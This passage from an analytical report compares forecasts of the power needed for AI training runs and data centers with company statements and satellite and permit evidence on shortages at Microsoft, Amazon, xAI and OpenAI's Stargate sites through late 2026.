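A year after its first analysis, Epoch AI worked with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization for the electricity industry, on a new forecast. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) estimated that the largest training runs then needed 100 to 150 MW and would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

The calculation uses growth rates. Power grows as fast as training compute, divided by the growth in efficiency and in the length of runs. Training compute was growing by a factor of 4.2 a year. Epoch AI and EPRI expected efficiency to improve by 33–52% a year, with the upper figure including a switch to 8-bit numbers, and runs to lengthen by 10–20% a year. With the middle of each range:

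4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6

Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the power of the largest run would grow by a factor of about 2.6 a year, with a range of 2.2 to 2.9. The historical factor was about 2.2. The forecast is faster mainly because runs were already lasting more than 100 days, and Epoch AI and EPRI doubted that they could keep lengthening by 26–50% a year. They noted that developers might accept slower growth in compute instead of building bigger clusters, which the upper end of the forecast requires.

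Epoch AI wrote in its summary that it had not modeled in detail the obstacles to supplying so much power. The range of 4 to 16 GW is therefore a forecast of what developers would want if the trend continued, and does not by itself show that power would run out. With the 8 GW in the 2024 supply estimate, a developer could complete the smaller runs in the range but not the larger ones. The new paper forecast more AI capacity, over 50 GW in the United States by 2030. If the largest developer could use 26% of that for one run, it would have 13 GW, still less than the top of the range.

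RAND, an American research institute, had reached a similar figure in January 2025. It estimated that one site hosting a large training run might need up to 1 GW by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*.

### Forecasts of total demand

Other forecasts covered whole countries or the world. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that data centers of all kinds would use 6.7–12% of American electricity in 2028. Smith and colleagues explain in the 2026 update that the laboratory adds up the equipment that manufacturers expect to ship, estimates how much electricity each device uses in a year, and simulates the cooling.

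According to EPRI, the 2024 range implies growth of 13–27% a year. American data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, so they would use about 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. That is an average draw of 37 to 66 GW, which would require 74 to 132 GW of capacity if data centers used half of it on average.

The 2026 update raised the share to 9.5–15.3%, but for 2030 rather than 2028. If use grew steadily to the update's central figure of 649 TWh, it would reach about 430 TWh in 2028, close to the middle of the 2024 range, so the laboratory's forecast changed less than it appears from the percentages. *AI for AI* (2026) puts American use in 2025 at just over 200 TWh, so most of the growth is still ahead.

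RAND's forecast was much larger. RAND's *Policy Currents* (2025) summarized it in February 2025, saying that AI data centers worldwide could need 10 GW of additional capacity that year, 68 GW in total by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives a worldwide total of about 21 GW for 2025. RAND assumed that the supply of AI chips would continue to grow exponentially. Its figure for 2025 was not too high, since Epoch AI later estimated worldwide AI capacity at about 30 GW at the end of that year.

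In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI used several methods to forecast worldwide AI power capacity in 2030, all starting from 10 GW. The growth of Nvidia's installed computing power, adjusted for efficiency, gave 120 GW, and an aggressive expansion of chip production gave 140 GW. If the largest cloud companies kept increasing their investment by 40% a year, capacity would reach 100 GW. Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast of 5% annual investment growth gave 60 GW. EPRI and Epoch AI assumed that half the world's AI capacity would be in the United States.

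### Why the totals differ

| Forecast | Date | What it counts | Main input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | One training cluster | Trend in training compute | 100 GW in 2030 |
| Epoch AI | August 2024 | One training run | Trend in training compute, less efficiency gains | 6 GW needed in 2030 |
| Epoch AI | August 2024 | AI data centers, US | Growth forecasts of utilities and analysts | 30 GW available in 2030 |
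| Berkeley Lab | December 2024 | All data centers, US | Equipment shipments | 74–132 GW in 2028 |
| RAND | January 2025 | AI data centers, world | Growth in chip supply | 327 GW in 2030 |
| EPRI | August 2025 | AI data centers, US | Chip sales and investment | Over 50 GW in 2030 |
| EPRI | August 2025 | One training run | Trend in training compute, less efficiency gains | 4–16 GW in 2030 |

RAND forecast 327 GW of AI data center capacity in 2030, and Epoch AI forecast 30 GW. Part of the gap is that RAND's figure is global, while Epoch AI's covers only the United States. If half the global capacity is in the United States, RAND's figure falls to about 164 GW, which is still more than five times Epoch AI's.

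The rest of the gap is less of a disagreement than it seems, because the two figures estimate different things. According to EPRI, RAND took its growth rate of 70% a year from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of chip production. The 327 GW is therefore roughly the power the chips would need if factories expanded as Epoch AI thought they could, while the 30 GW is the power that would be available to AI if supply grew as utilities expected. In Dunnmon and colleagues' formula, the first is an estimate of P_C and the second of P_A, and the difference between them is the predicted power shortage. Citing 327 GW as a forecast of what companies will build assumes that no such shortage will occur.

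EPRI used the same 70% growth rate and got 140 GW worldwide, less than half of RAND's total. Its calculation runs from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, while RAND's numbers are consistent with growth through the end of 2030. The extra year of growth at 70% accounts for most of the difference.

Forecasts based on requests to utilities can count some data centers more than once, because a developer can ask several utilities to supply the same project and build it with whichever answers first. The Texas grid operator forecast in 2025 that data centers for AI and cryptocurrency would add 33 GW of demand by 2031, according to *AI for AI*. That is more than Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for AI in the entire country. London Economics International (2025), a consulting firm, reported that developers had incentives to submit duplicate requests and that industry reports showed they were doing so.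 Rhodium Group, a research firm, also warns that interconnection requests lead to overestimates.

London Economics International compared the American forecasts with the world's chip production. The projected data centers would need 90% of all the chips made worldwide through 2030, which the firm called unrealistic, CIO Dive reported. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, had commissioned the study, and utilities were using high forecasts to justify new power plants. The objection is still a good one, since other countries are buying chips too. It implies that chips would run out before American data centers could use all the power they had requested. But requesting power doesn't guarantee getting it, so the study doesn't show whether the data centers that do get chips will also get power.

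Newer forecasts also tend to be higher than older ones. According to Rhodium Group, EPRI raised its estimate of data center demand in 2030 by 55–65% over its 2024 figures. James (2026), in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*, reported that the research firm BloombergNEF expected American data centers to need 194 GW in 2035, up from its forecasts of 106 GW seven months earlier and about 78 GW in April 2025. Epoch AI's supply estimate used the much lower utility and analyst forecasts of 2024. Higher forecasts could lead utilities to build more, but they could also mean that more developers are asking for power they will never use.

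### Training runs in 2026

The forecasts for 2030 can't be scored yet, but growth of four times a year implies a figure for 2026:

2e29 ÷ 4⁴ ≈ 8e26 FLOP

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, appears to have been ahead of Epoch AI's path. EPRI estimated that the model took about 4e26 FLOP to train and that the data center needed about 150 MW. Epoch AI's path did not have the largest runs reaching 4e26 FLOP until 2026.

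*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Most of these models therefore used at most an eighth of the compute of the largest run on Epoch AI's path.

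The comparison is not quite fair, because the path is for the largest run in the world and Anthropic was describing most of its own runs. Vladimir Nesov, a commentator who replied to backslashN, pointed out that the company's biggest models could be larger without contradicting the statement. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3e26 FLOP and that its successor, which Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027, would take about 1.5e27. He had previously expected 6e27 for a 2027 model. If his new guesses are right, Anthropic's largest runs are roughly six to nine months behind the path.

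Other developers may be using more compute. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, covered further remarks by Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish. He said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used for Claude and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. He also said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data.

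The power involved is small. At Llama 3.1's rate, and over the same 72 days, a run of 1e26 FLOP would need about 68 MW:

(1e26 ÷ 4e25) × 27 MW ≈ 68 MW

Even the 1.5e27 FLOP that Nesov guessed for the next model would take about 1 GW on the old hardware, and less on newer chips. Yet EPRI reported in August 2025 that Anthropic expected frontier training runs to require linked clusters drawing 5 GW by 2027. That prediction has a year left, but there is little sign of it coming true in Anthropic's own models.

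Smaller training runs could also result from a power shortage, because a company that can't get enough electricity has a reason to train smaller models and improve its algorithms. McCandlish attributed the smaller runs to better algorithms, and said that compute was still an important foundation for AI research. But the figures do weaken any forecast that uses the largest training run to measure the need for power. In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that the leading company could devote 80% of its capacity to one run. A year later, it estimated that AI companies divided their power about equally between training, research experiments and inference (running finished models for users). Inference and experiments can use many separate sites, so if power limits AI in the next few years, it is more likely to limit total capacity than to prevent one enormous training run.

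## What companies said was holding them back

When a company tells investors that it can't meet demand and names the input it lacks, it is describing a current shortage. That is stronger evidence of a binding limit than a forecast is, but it is still the company's own account, and often incomplete.

### Chips and energy in 2024 and early 2025

In statements ten days apart in April 2024, Musk said xAI was short of chips and Zuckerberg said Meta was short of energy. Both could have been right, because what limits a company depends on what it has already secured.

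Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts on 29 October 2025 that for the past few years the company had been short of "the space or the power" for its processors, and not really short of the processors themselves. She added that this was the language the company used (Microsoft, 2025). If her account is right, the shortage at Microsoft had moved from chips to data centers well before most of the forecasts said it would.

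Other companies still disagreed in 2025 about what was holding them back. Google named the grid in February, and Musk named chips in May. The reported shortage of grid power at the Abilene campus involved only one site, and the report didn't come from Oracle.

### Nadella's unused chips

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the most quoted statement about a power shortage in autumn 2025 on the Bg2 podcast, where he and OpenAI's Sam Altman were guests. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*, the host, Brad Gerstner, asked whether they agreed with Jensen Huang that there was no chance of a computing glut in the next two to three years.

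Nadella answered that nobody can really predict cycles of supply and demand. He said Microsoft's biggest issue was power and "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power", rather than a glut. Failing to do that could leave "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", he said, and "that is my problem today". He said he was short of "warm shells" to plug chips into, not of chips.

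TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* reported this as a direct statement that Microsoft had such chips. That is a reasonable reading, but Nadella began with a hypothetical, and "that is my problem" could refer to the slow construction as much as to the chips. He didn't say how many chips were waiting, where they were or for how long. His words would fit anything from a few thousand processors waiting a month for an electrician to a billion dollars' worth waiting a year for a substation.

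Hood's remarks on the October call suggest that the stock of unused chips was not very large. She said that processors and storage equipment aren't needed until customers' contracts start, which means that Microsoft tries to buy them late. She also said that Microsoft was increasing its spending on GPUs (the processors used for AI) and CPUs (ordinary processors). A company with a large stock of chips it couldn't use would have had a reason to slow its buying. But Microsoft may have been buying for buildings that were about to open, since Nadella said on the same call that its AI capacity would grow by more than 80% in the fiscal year ending in June 2026.

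The remark is still important evidence, because the head of one of the largest buyers made the awkward admission that he had, or was close to having, chips he couldn't power. But it applies only to Microsoft in late 2025, and doesn't show how much computing the company lost.

### Electricity and finished buildings

Techzine's *Satya Nadella* describes shells as empty data center buildings with the necessary infrastructure, such as power, already in place. A company can lack shells because a utility can't deliver electricity to a building that is otherwise ready, in which case a new power plant or transmission line would help. It can also lack them because a site has electricity but the builders haven't finished. The company then needs electricians, transformers, cooling equipment or an earlier start.

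Nadella's wording could describe a shortage of power or a shortage of finished data centers. Taken literally, "builds done fast enough close to power" means that some places had power, but Microsoft hadn't built enough in them. Hood's phrase, "the space or the power", doesn't separate the two shortages either. Their statements are good evidence that Microsoft was short of data centers with power connected, but much weaker evidence that the United States was short of electricity, although many people have quoted Nadella to support that claim.

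Microsoft's own decisions may also have contributed. Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025) suggested that a lack of power might explain why the company had slowed data center construction earlier that year. But slowing construction in the spring could also have left Microsoft with fewer finished buildings in the autumn. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes Microsoft as going "all-in" on AI in 2023 and 2024, when it built and leased some of the world's largest data centers for OpenAI, and then entering a "Big Pause". Hood said that she had expected supply to catch up with demand and that it had not. The pause and an underestimate of demand could both have contributed, since a company that underestimates demand has less reason to build quickly.

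Some of the delay occurred after the chips arrived. In July 2026 Hood told analysts that over the previous 90 days Microsoft had shortened the time it took to plug in processors, and that customers quickly paid for the extra capacity. Microsoft said Azure, its cloud computing business, grew faster than expected because new capacity was delivered earlier and existing processors were used more efficiently. If better procedures can bring chips online sooner, not all of the earlier wait was for electricity.

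In the quarter to September 2025, Microsoft also raised the output of each GPU running GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by more than 30%, which added capacity for those models without requiring more buildings. Such gains are more valuable when data center shells are scarce, because the company can sell the extra capacity at once.

### Memory prices and late deliveries in 2026

In October 2025 Hood expected Microsoft to be short of capacity until at least June 2026. In July 2026 she said that demand still exceeded supply "in a relatively extreme moment" and pointed to prices on the spot market, where companies rent or buy computing at short notice. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent firm that follows the company, noted that she did not estimate when the shortage might ease.

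But the explanations had changed. In April 2026 Hood said that Microsoft planned capital spending of $190 billion for the year, and that about $25 billion of it came from higher prices for memory chips and other components, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That is about 13% of the total. Microsoft was evidently paying the higher prices, so they don't show a shortage that stopped construction, but they do show that the supply of components had become tight while power was getting most of the attention.

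The company's purchases also changed. The table splits its quarterly capital spending into short-lived assets, mainly processors, and long-lived assets, mainly data centers. The amounts are approximate because Hood gave only rough fractions.

| Quarter ending | Capital spending | Short-lived assets | Long-lived assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $34.9 billion | $17 billion | $17 billion |
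| June 2026 | $41 billion | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| September 2026 | $45.2 billion | $34 billion | $11 billion |

These figures suggest that Microsoft's shortage of finished buildings had eased, since a company with nowhere to plug in its chips would not be expected to spend twice as much on them a year later. Higher prices explain part of the increase, but the extra $25 billion, spread evenly over the year, would come to about $6 billion a quarter, less than the $10 billion rise in short-lived spending between September 2025 and June 2026. The last row is harder to compare with the others because in July 2026 Microsoft began assuming that its data centers would last 25 years instead of 15, which under accounting rules moved many of its leases out of capital spending.

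The same change cut the forecast for 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion without changing what Microsoft planned to build. On 28 October 2026 Hood lowered the forecast again, to $170 billion, this time because some contracts for computing from outside suppliers had slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). These suppliers probably included neoclouds, smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI processors.

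Azure kept growing despite the delay. Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*, reported that Azure's revenue rose more than 48% from a year earlier, to $33.17 billion. Growth had been 40% in the quarter to September 2025, shortly before Hood and Nadella described their shortage of space and power, and 43% in the quarter to June 2026. Revenue is an imperfect measure of computing, since it includes ordinary cloud services and changes with prices. Even so, a rise in growth from 40% to 48% within a year is hard to reconcile with a cap. It fits a company that was adding capacity quickly and could have sold more.

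In early November, Bloomberg and CNBC reported that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with neoclouds, including CoreWeave. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) notes that the reports relied on people familiar with the discussions and that Microsoft did not confirm them. Bloomberg also reported that Microsoft was winding down its use of Oracle's AI cloud. A company desperate for computing would be unlikely to drop suppliers, though it might drop late or expensive ones.

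CNBC reported that neoclouds were under pressure from borrowing costs, heavy debt and uncertainty about how fast AI infrastructure would expand. Alphabet's investors were also worried about money. The company's purchases of property and equipment passed $51 billion in the quarter to September 2026, and its stock fell sharply after it reported burning more cash.

### Amazon and the gigawatts companies add

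Amazon described its shortage in October 2026 mostly in terms of demand. Chief executive Andy Jassy had said that customers had already booked the capacity of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027, according to *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026). On the 29 October earnings call, he said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

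Jassy's figure allows a rough estimate of how much power Amazon needs for new chips. A year has about 31.5 million seconds:

31.5 million ÷ 14 ≈ 2.25 million chips a year

These chips would need about 3.8 GW of facility power at Epoch AI's figure of 1.7 kW for each H100, or about 6 GW at the 2.7 kW, including spare generators, that Musk counted for each of Nvidia's newer GB300 processors. The true number depends on the mix of Nvidia's chips and Amazon's own Trainium chips, and on how many old chips Amazon removes to make room. But on either assumption, a year of installations at Amazon's pace would need power equal to 13–20% of the AI power capacity that Epoch AI estimated for the whole world at the end of 2025.

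Amazon found a lot of power in a year, though it may have wanted more, since full booking means that some customers had to wait. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS revenue had grown 39.3% from a year earlier, its fastest rate in nearly five years, and projected growth of over 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Jassy evidently didn't expect power, or anything else, to slow AWS down in those years.

Amazon also planned to offer Trainium outside its own data centers by the end of 2027. According to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, Jassy said customers had been asking for this. The plan is only a hint that Amazon expected to have more chips than places to run them. Buyers would provide their own buildings and electricity, which would help with such a shortage, but Amazon may also have just wanted to compete with Nvidia.

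Microsoft's statements about new capacity are hard to convert into gigawatts. In October 2025 Nadella said that the company would roughly double its total data center footprint in two years, or about 41% growth a year, but he did not say whether "footprint" meant floor area or power. He also said that the Fairwater site in Wisconsin would grow to 2 GW, while Epoch AI expected it to reach 3.3 GW on completion. Both figures are for planned capacity. A year later, *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reported that Microsoft had added 24 data centers in one quarter. That is about one every four days, but a data center can draw anywhere from a few megawatts to several hundred.

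### The record by date

The table lists the shortages and delays that companies or their executives described. It leaves out complaints about high prices when the company could still buy what it needed.

| Date | Company | What it said was short or late | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | xAI | Advanced chips for training Grok 2 | Chips |
| April 2024 | Meta | Energy for bigger clusters | Power |
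| February 2025 | Google | Grid capacity for data centers | Power |
| May 2025 | xAI | Chips, with power generation next | Chips |
| October 2025 | Microsoft | Space or power for processors, over the past few years | Power and buildings |
| Autumn 2025 | Microsoft | Warm shells close to power | Power and buildings |
| July 2026 | Microsoft | Available capacity | Not specified |
| October 2026 | Microsoft | Computing from outside suppliers | Not specified |
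| October 2026 | Amazon | Capacity, with most of 2027 already booked | Not specified |

Companies named power most often in 2025. By late 2026 Microsoft and Amazon were speaking of capacity in general, and Microsoft complained more specifically about component prices and late suppliers. This is some evidence that electricity had become a less distinct problem for them, but not proof, because a power shortage could cause a late delivery or a fully booked data center. Microsoft also accounts for more of the table than any other company, so the change from 2025 to 2026 may reflect its own construction schedule more than conditions across the industry.

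### Why a company names one shortage and not another

A company short of several things tends to name the one holding up its next project. If Microsoft had chips for 10 GW, buildings for 9 GW and memory for 9.5 GW, it would complain about buildings. Once it finished another gigawatt of buildings, it would complain about memory, even though memory was no scarcer than before. A change in what executives name is therefore good evidence that the limit has moved, but it doesn't show much about how close the next limit is.

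"Capacity" can mean chips, buildings, electricity or all of them working together, and it also depends on whom the company chooses to serve. Hood said in October 2025 that Microsoft gave computing first to its own products, such as the Copilot assistant, and to its researchers, so Azure's customers probably bore most of the shortage. She could not give a number when an analyst asked how much revenue Azure had lost. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Copilot still came before Azure in July 2026. Nadella also said that Microsoft turned down some business it could have served because the demand was too concentrated in one customer, place or type of computing. Azure could have served more customers with the same electricity if Microsoft had made other choices.

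Executives also have reasons to prefer some explanations. Blaming a utility for missed sales is more comfortable than blaming weak demand or poor planning. This matters less for Microsoft, whose revenue beat expectations both when it complained about power and a year later. But saying that chips lacked only a place to run could reassure investors who feared that companies were buying too many. Hood made her remark about space and power when an analyst asked whether the industry was in a bubble, and Nadella made his when asked about a glut.

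Companies gave different explanations for the delays of autumn 2026. Microsoft said that outside suppliers had delivered late. IREN, a neocloud, postponed a revenue target from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027, citing a customer's design revision and supplier scheduling. IREN didn't name the customer, but CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked it to upgrade networking equipment, which delayed the start of service for some of the capacity. If so, Microsoft was waiting partly for a change it had requested, and more electricity would not have brought that capacity online sooner.

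## What satellite images and permits show at the sites

Companies choose which delays to mention, but they can't easily hide a large AI data center. Its cooling equipment stands outdoors, its backup generators usually need a public air-quality permit, and satellites photograph the land every few days. Epoch AI combines this evidence with company disclosures to estimate how much power each site can use and when each building started running.

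### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power they can use. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in an image and measures features such as the number and width of their fans. It uses the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and then calculates:

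IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. Their estimated capacity from the model was 210.5 MW, close to the roughly 212 MW calculated from the water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute listed in a permit.

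Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1,000 MW probably has between 700 and 1,400 MW. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the group first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size. When a company discloses how many chips it has installed, Epoch AI can multiply that number by the server power needed per chip, a method it considers more reliable.

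### Deciding when a building is running

An ordinary satellite image can't show whether electricity is reaching the chips. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. It assumes a later date if the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then, and it uses company statements when they exist.

The images are therefore a poor way to detect the buildings that would best prove a power shortage. A data center with a roof, chillers and generators but no working power connection would look finished, and Epoch AI could list it as operating. In a similar case, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the operating capacity of the Abilene campus at 0.6 GW on 17 April 2026 because four buildings looked complete. Five days later, Oracle implied in a post that only two were running. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction to about 0.3 GW.

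### Which sites the database covers

Epoch AI's database started in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it had grown to 86 sites and an estimated 44% by September 2026. By the end of November it had 99 sites, with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Much of that growth came from adding sites that already existed, so the totals don't measure how fast the industry is growing.

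Large and successful projects are the easiest to find because they get news coverage and need more land. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* generally lists only sites with at least about 100 MW of planned IT power. Developers must also have started construction and be likely to finish. A project abandoned while waiting for a grid connection would therefore probably never appear.

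The way sites were selected for the database matters less for the size of the largest site, because adding a missing site could raise that figure but not lower it. But the selection means the database can't be used to estimate what share of projects fail.

### The growth of the largest sites

The largest site's IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. The highest computing capacity at any one site has doubled every seven months, growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. The table shows the successive records, mostly from data Epoch AI published in June 2026.

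| Date | Site | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion, Nebraska | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | xAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
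| February 2026 | Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Tennessee | xAI | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | xAI | 1,475,000 |

The last two rows come from later updates. In them, the record reaches 18 times its August 2024 level, which means it doubled slightly faster than every seven months. Dividing the two annual factors shows that computing per watt improved by about 43% a year at the record sites, compared with the long-run average of 28% for AI chips.

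Power at the largest sites has grown slightly faster than the yearly doubling reported in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The data sets differ, but there is no sign that growth slowed after executives began warning about power. A shortage could still have kept the largest sites smaller than their owners wanted.

Plans for the next two years suggest slower growth. The largest site under construction in early November 2026 was Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expected to reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. If the record for the largest site kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's 1,246 MW in late November, it would be about 4,000 MW by then. But xAI built most of Colossus 2 in 16 months, so the site that holds the record in mid-2028 may not be under construction yet.

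All the record holders are American. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. This is only one site, but it fits the judgment that China is short of advanced chips and has plenty of electricity.

### Colossus 1 and 2

xAI avoided waiting for the grid by bringing its own generators. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, from a firm that tracks power and data center projects, reports that the first mobile generators reached Colossus 1 in June 2024 and that the site was running by September. The original permit covered 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs later showed 35.

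By May 2025, the local utility was supplying Colossus 1 with 150 MW. Cleanview believes, based on satellite images, that a second substation has raised this to 300 MW. xAI has since removed most of the turbines and kept 12, with a combined capacity of about 198 MW. On-site generation at Colossus 1 was therefore mostly a stopgap until grid power was available.

At Colossus 2, it was still the only source of power in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing, beside an existing warehouse, to February 2025 and the first chips to October. IT power rose from 239 MW that month to 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June. The electricity comes from an old power plant site across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

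Environmental groups suing xAI in April thought there were 33 turbines in Southaven. Mississippi's environmental regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in images from mid-May, with a total capacity of about 1.3 GW. The regulator exempts the turbines from permits for up to a year because they sit on trailers. It has approved 41 permanent generators, but xAI had installed none by mid-May. When the NAACP, a civil rights group, asked a court to shut down the turbines, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

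xAI thus built what became the world's largest AI data center without a grid connection, but its power supply depended on a disputed legal exemption. Another developer might not be willing to take that risk, or might not find a regulator that allowed it.

### New Carlisle

Amazon built its Indiana site for Anthropic and powered it from the grid. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first land clearing to February 2024. Seven buildings with 398 MW of IT power were running by June 2025. Capacity reached 626 MW in December 2025, 910 MW in March 2026 and 1,037 MW in October.

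These figures are less certain than those for most sites because Amazon cools the buildings with outside air, which leaves no large external cooling units to count. Epoch AI relies on permits and chip data instead, and infers most of the dates from finished roofs and generators. One date has better support because the head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which matches the first seven buildings.

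Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* also reports, from its own satellite analysis, that the site passed 1 GW in March 2026, before any of its rivals. The first gigawatt AI data center therefore ran on grid power, at a time when many developers considered the grid too slow. This is good evidence that some American utilities could supply a very large site, but Amazon may have secured the connection before competition for power became intense.

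Claims about construction speed depend on which date is counted as the start. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) said construction began in September 2024 and seven buildings were running within seven months. Amazon took about 16 months to build the same buildings, measured from the first land clearing.

### Stargate Abilene

The developer Crusoe built the Abilene campus in Texas, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The campus has eight buildings, each with 103 MW of IT power. Crusoe combined a grid connection with a 360 MW gas plant on the site.

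The first building was running in September 2025, 16 months after land clearing began, and the second followed in December. Then the project fell behind. The third and fourth buildings were due to be finished in March 2026, according to building permits, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that both looked complete on 24 March. It estimates that they started operating in late May, but Cleanview reported that they were still offline in June. By 10 September, Oracle had delivered six buildings to OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started around 1 November, although Oracle had given no date for them.

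Two buildings with room for about 250,000 H100-equivalents therefore looked finished for at least a month before they were running, and perhaps for much longer. It isn't clear that they lacked electricity. At Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW of facility power per building, four buildings needed about 590 MW, and the gas plant and an existing 200 MW substation could nominally supply about 560 MW. According to Cleanview, The Information reported that faults in power and cooling equipment took the campus offline for days at a time during its first winter. Equipment trouble or slow installation inside the buildings seems a more likely explanation than a power shortage, though a larger substation that looked complete only in July may also have delayed them.

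OpenAI had planned to expand the campus to 2.1 GW but dropped the idea in March 2026, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW project. A list of cancellations might include OpenAI's decision even though another company is building there.

Abilene was also the only one of OpenAI's seven American Stargate sites in operation. In April 2026, developers planned more than 9 GW at these sites by 2029. With the Abilene figure corrected, about 0.3 GW, or 3%, was running. Epoch AI saw signs of development at all seven sites. Four of them, with 6.6 GW of the planned capacity, were to get at least some of their power from on-site plants. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, the second Texas campus still had no operating capacity in July, and its developer had promised to hand over the first building in late 2026.

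### The New Mexico site

The developers of the Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, planned to use on-site gas turbines instead of the grid, but still faced a delay in getting power. They had planned to start construction in late 2025 and begin operating in late 2026. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, written for SemiAnalysis, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) used public filings to trace the delay.

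The developers split the generation into two plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a stricter permit. State regulators calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. They ordered a public hearing and received about 7,155 comments. In April 2026, Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and switched to fuel cells, which pollute much less but still need gas.

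The gas was due to arrive through a new pipeline by 15 August 2026. In March, the New Mexico State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expected the first power in 2029. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* showed structural work on the main buildings in June but no finished roofs. Epoch AI still expected completion in 2028.

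Power was holding up the project here, since the developers had customers, land and a contract for gas. The delay came from permits, the route for one pipeline, and opposition to both, rather than from a lack of power plants or a queue to connect to the grid.

### Gigawatt sites compared with the forecasts

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. The results below use its later estimates of IT power, multiplied by its usual ratio of facility power to IT power where it gives no figure for the site.

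| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Result by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | Passed in March |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Passed by June |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | About 0.8 GW |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | About 0.8 GW |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | Passed around November |

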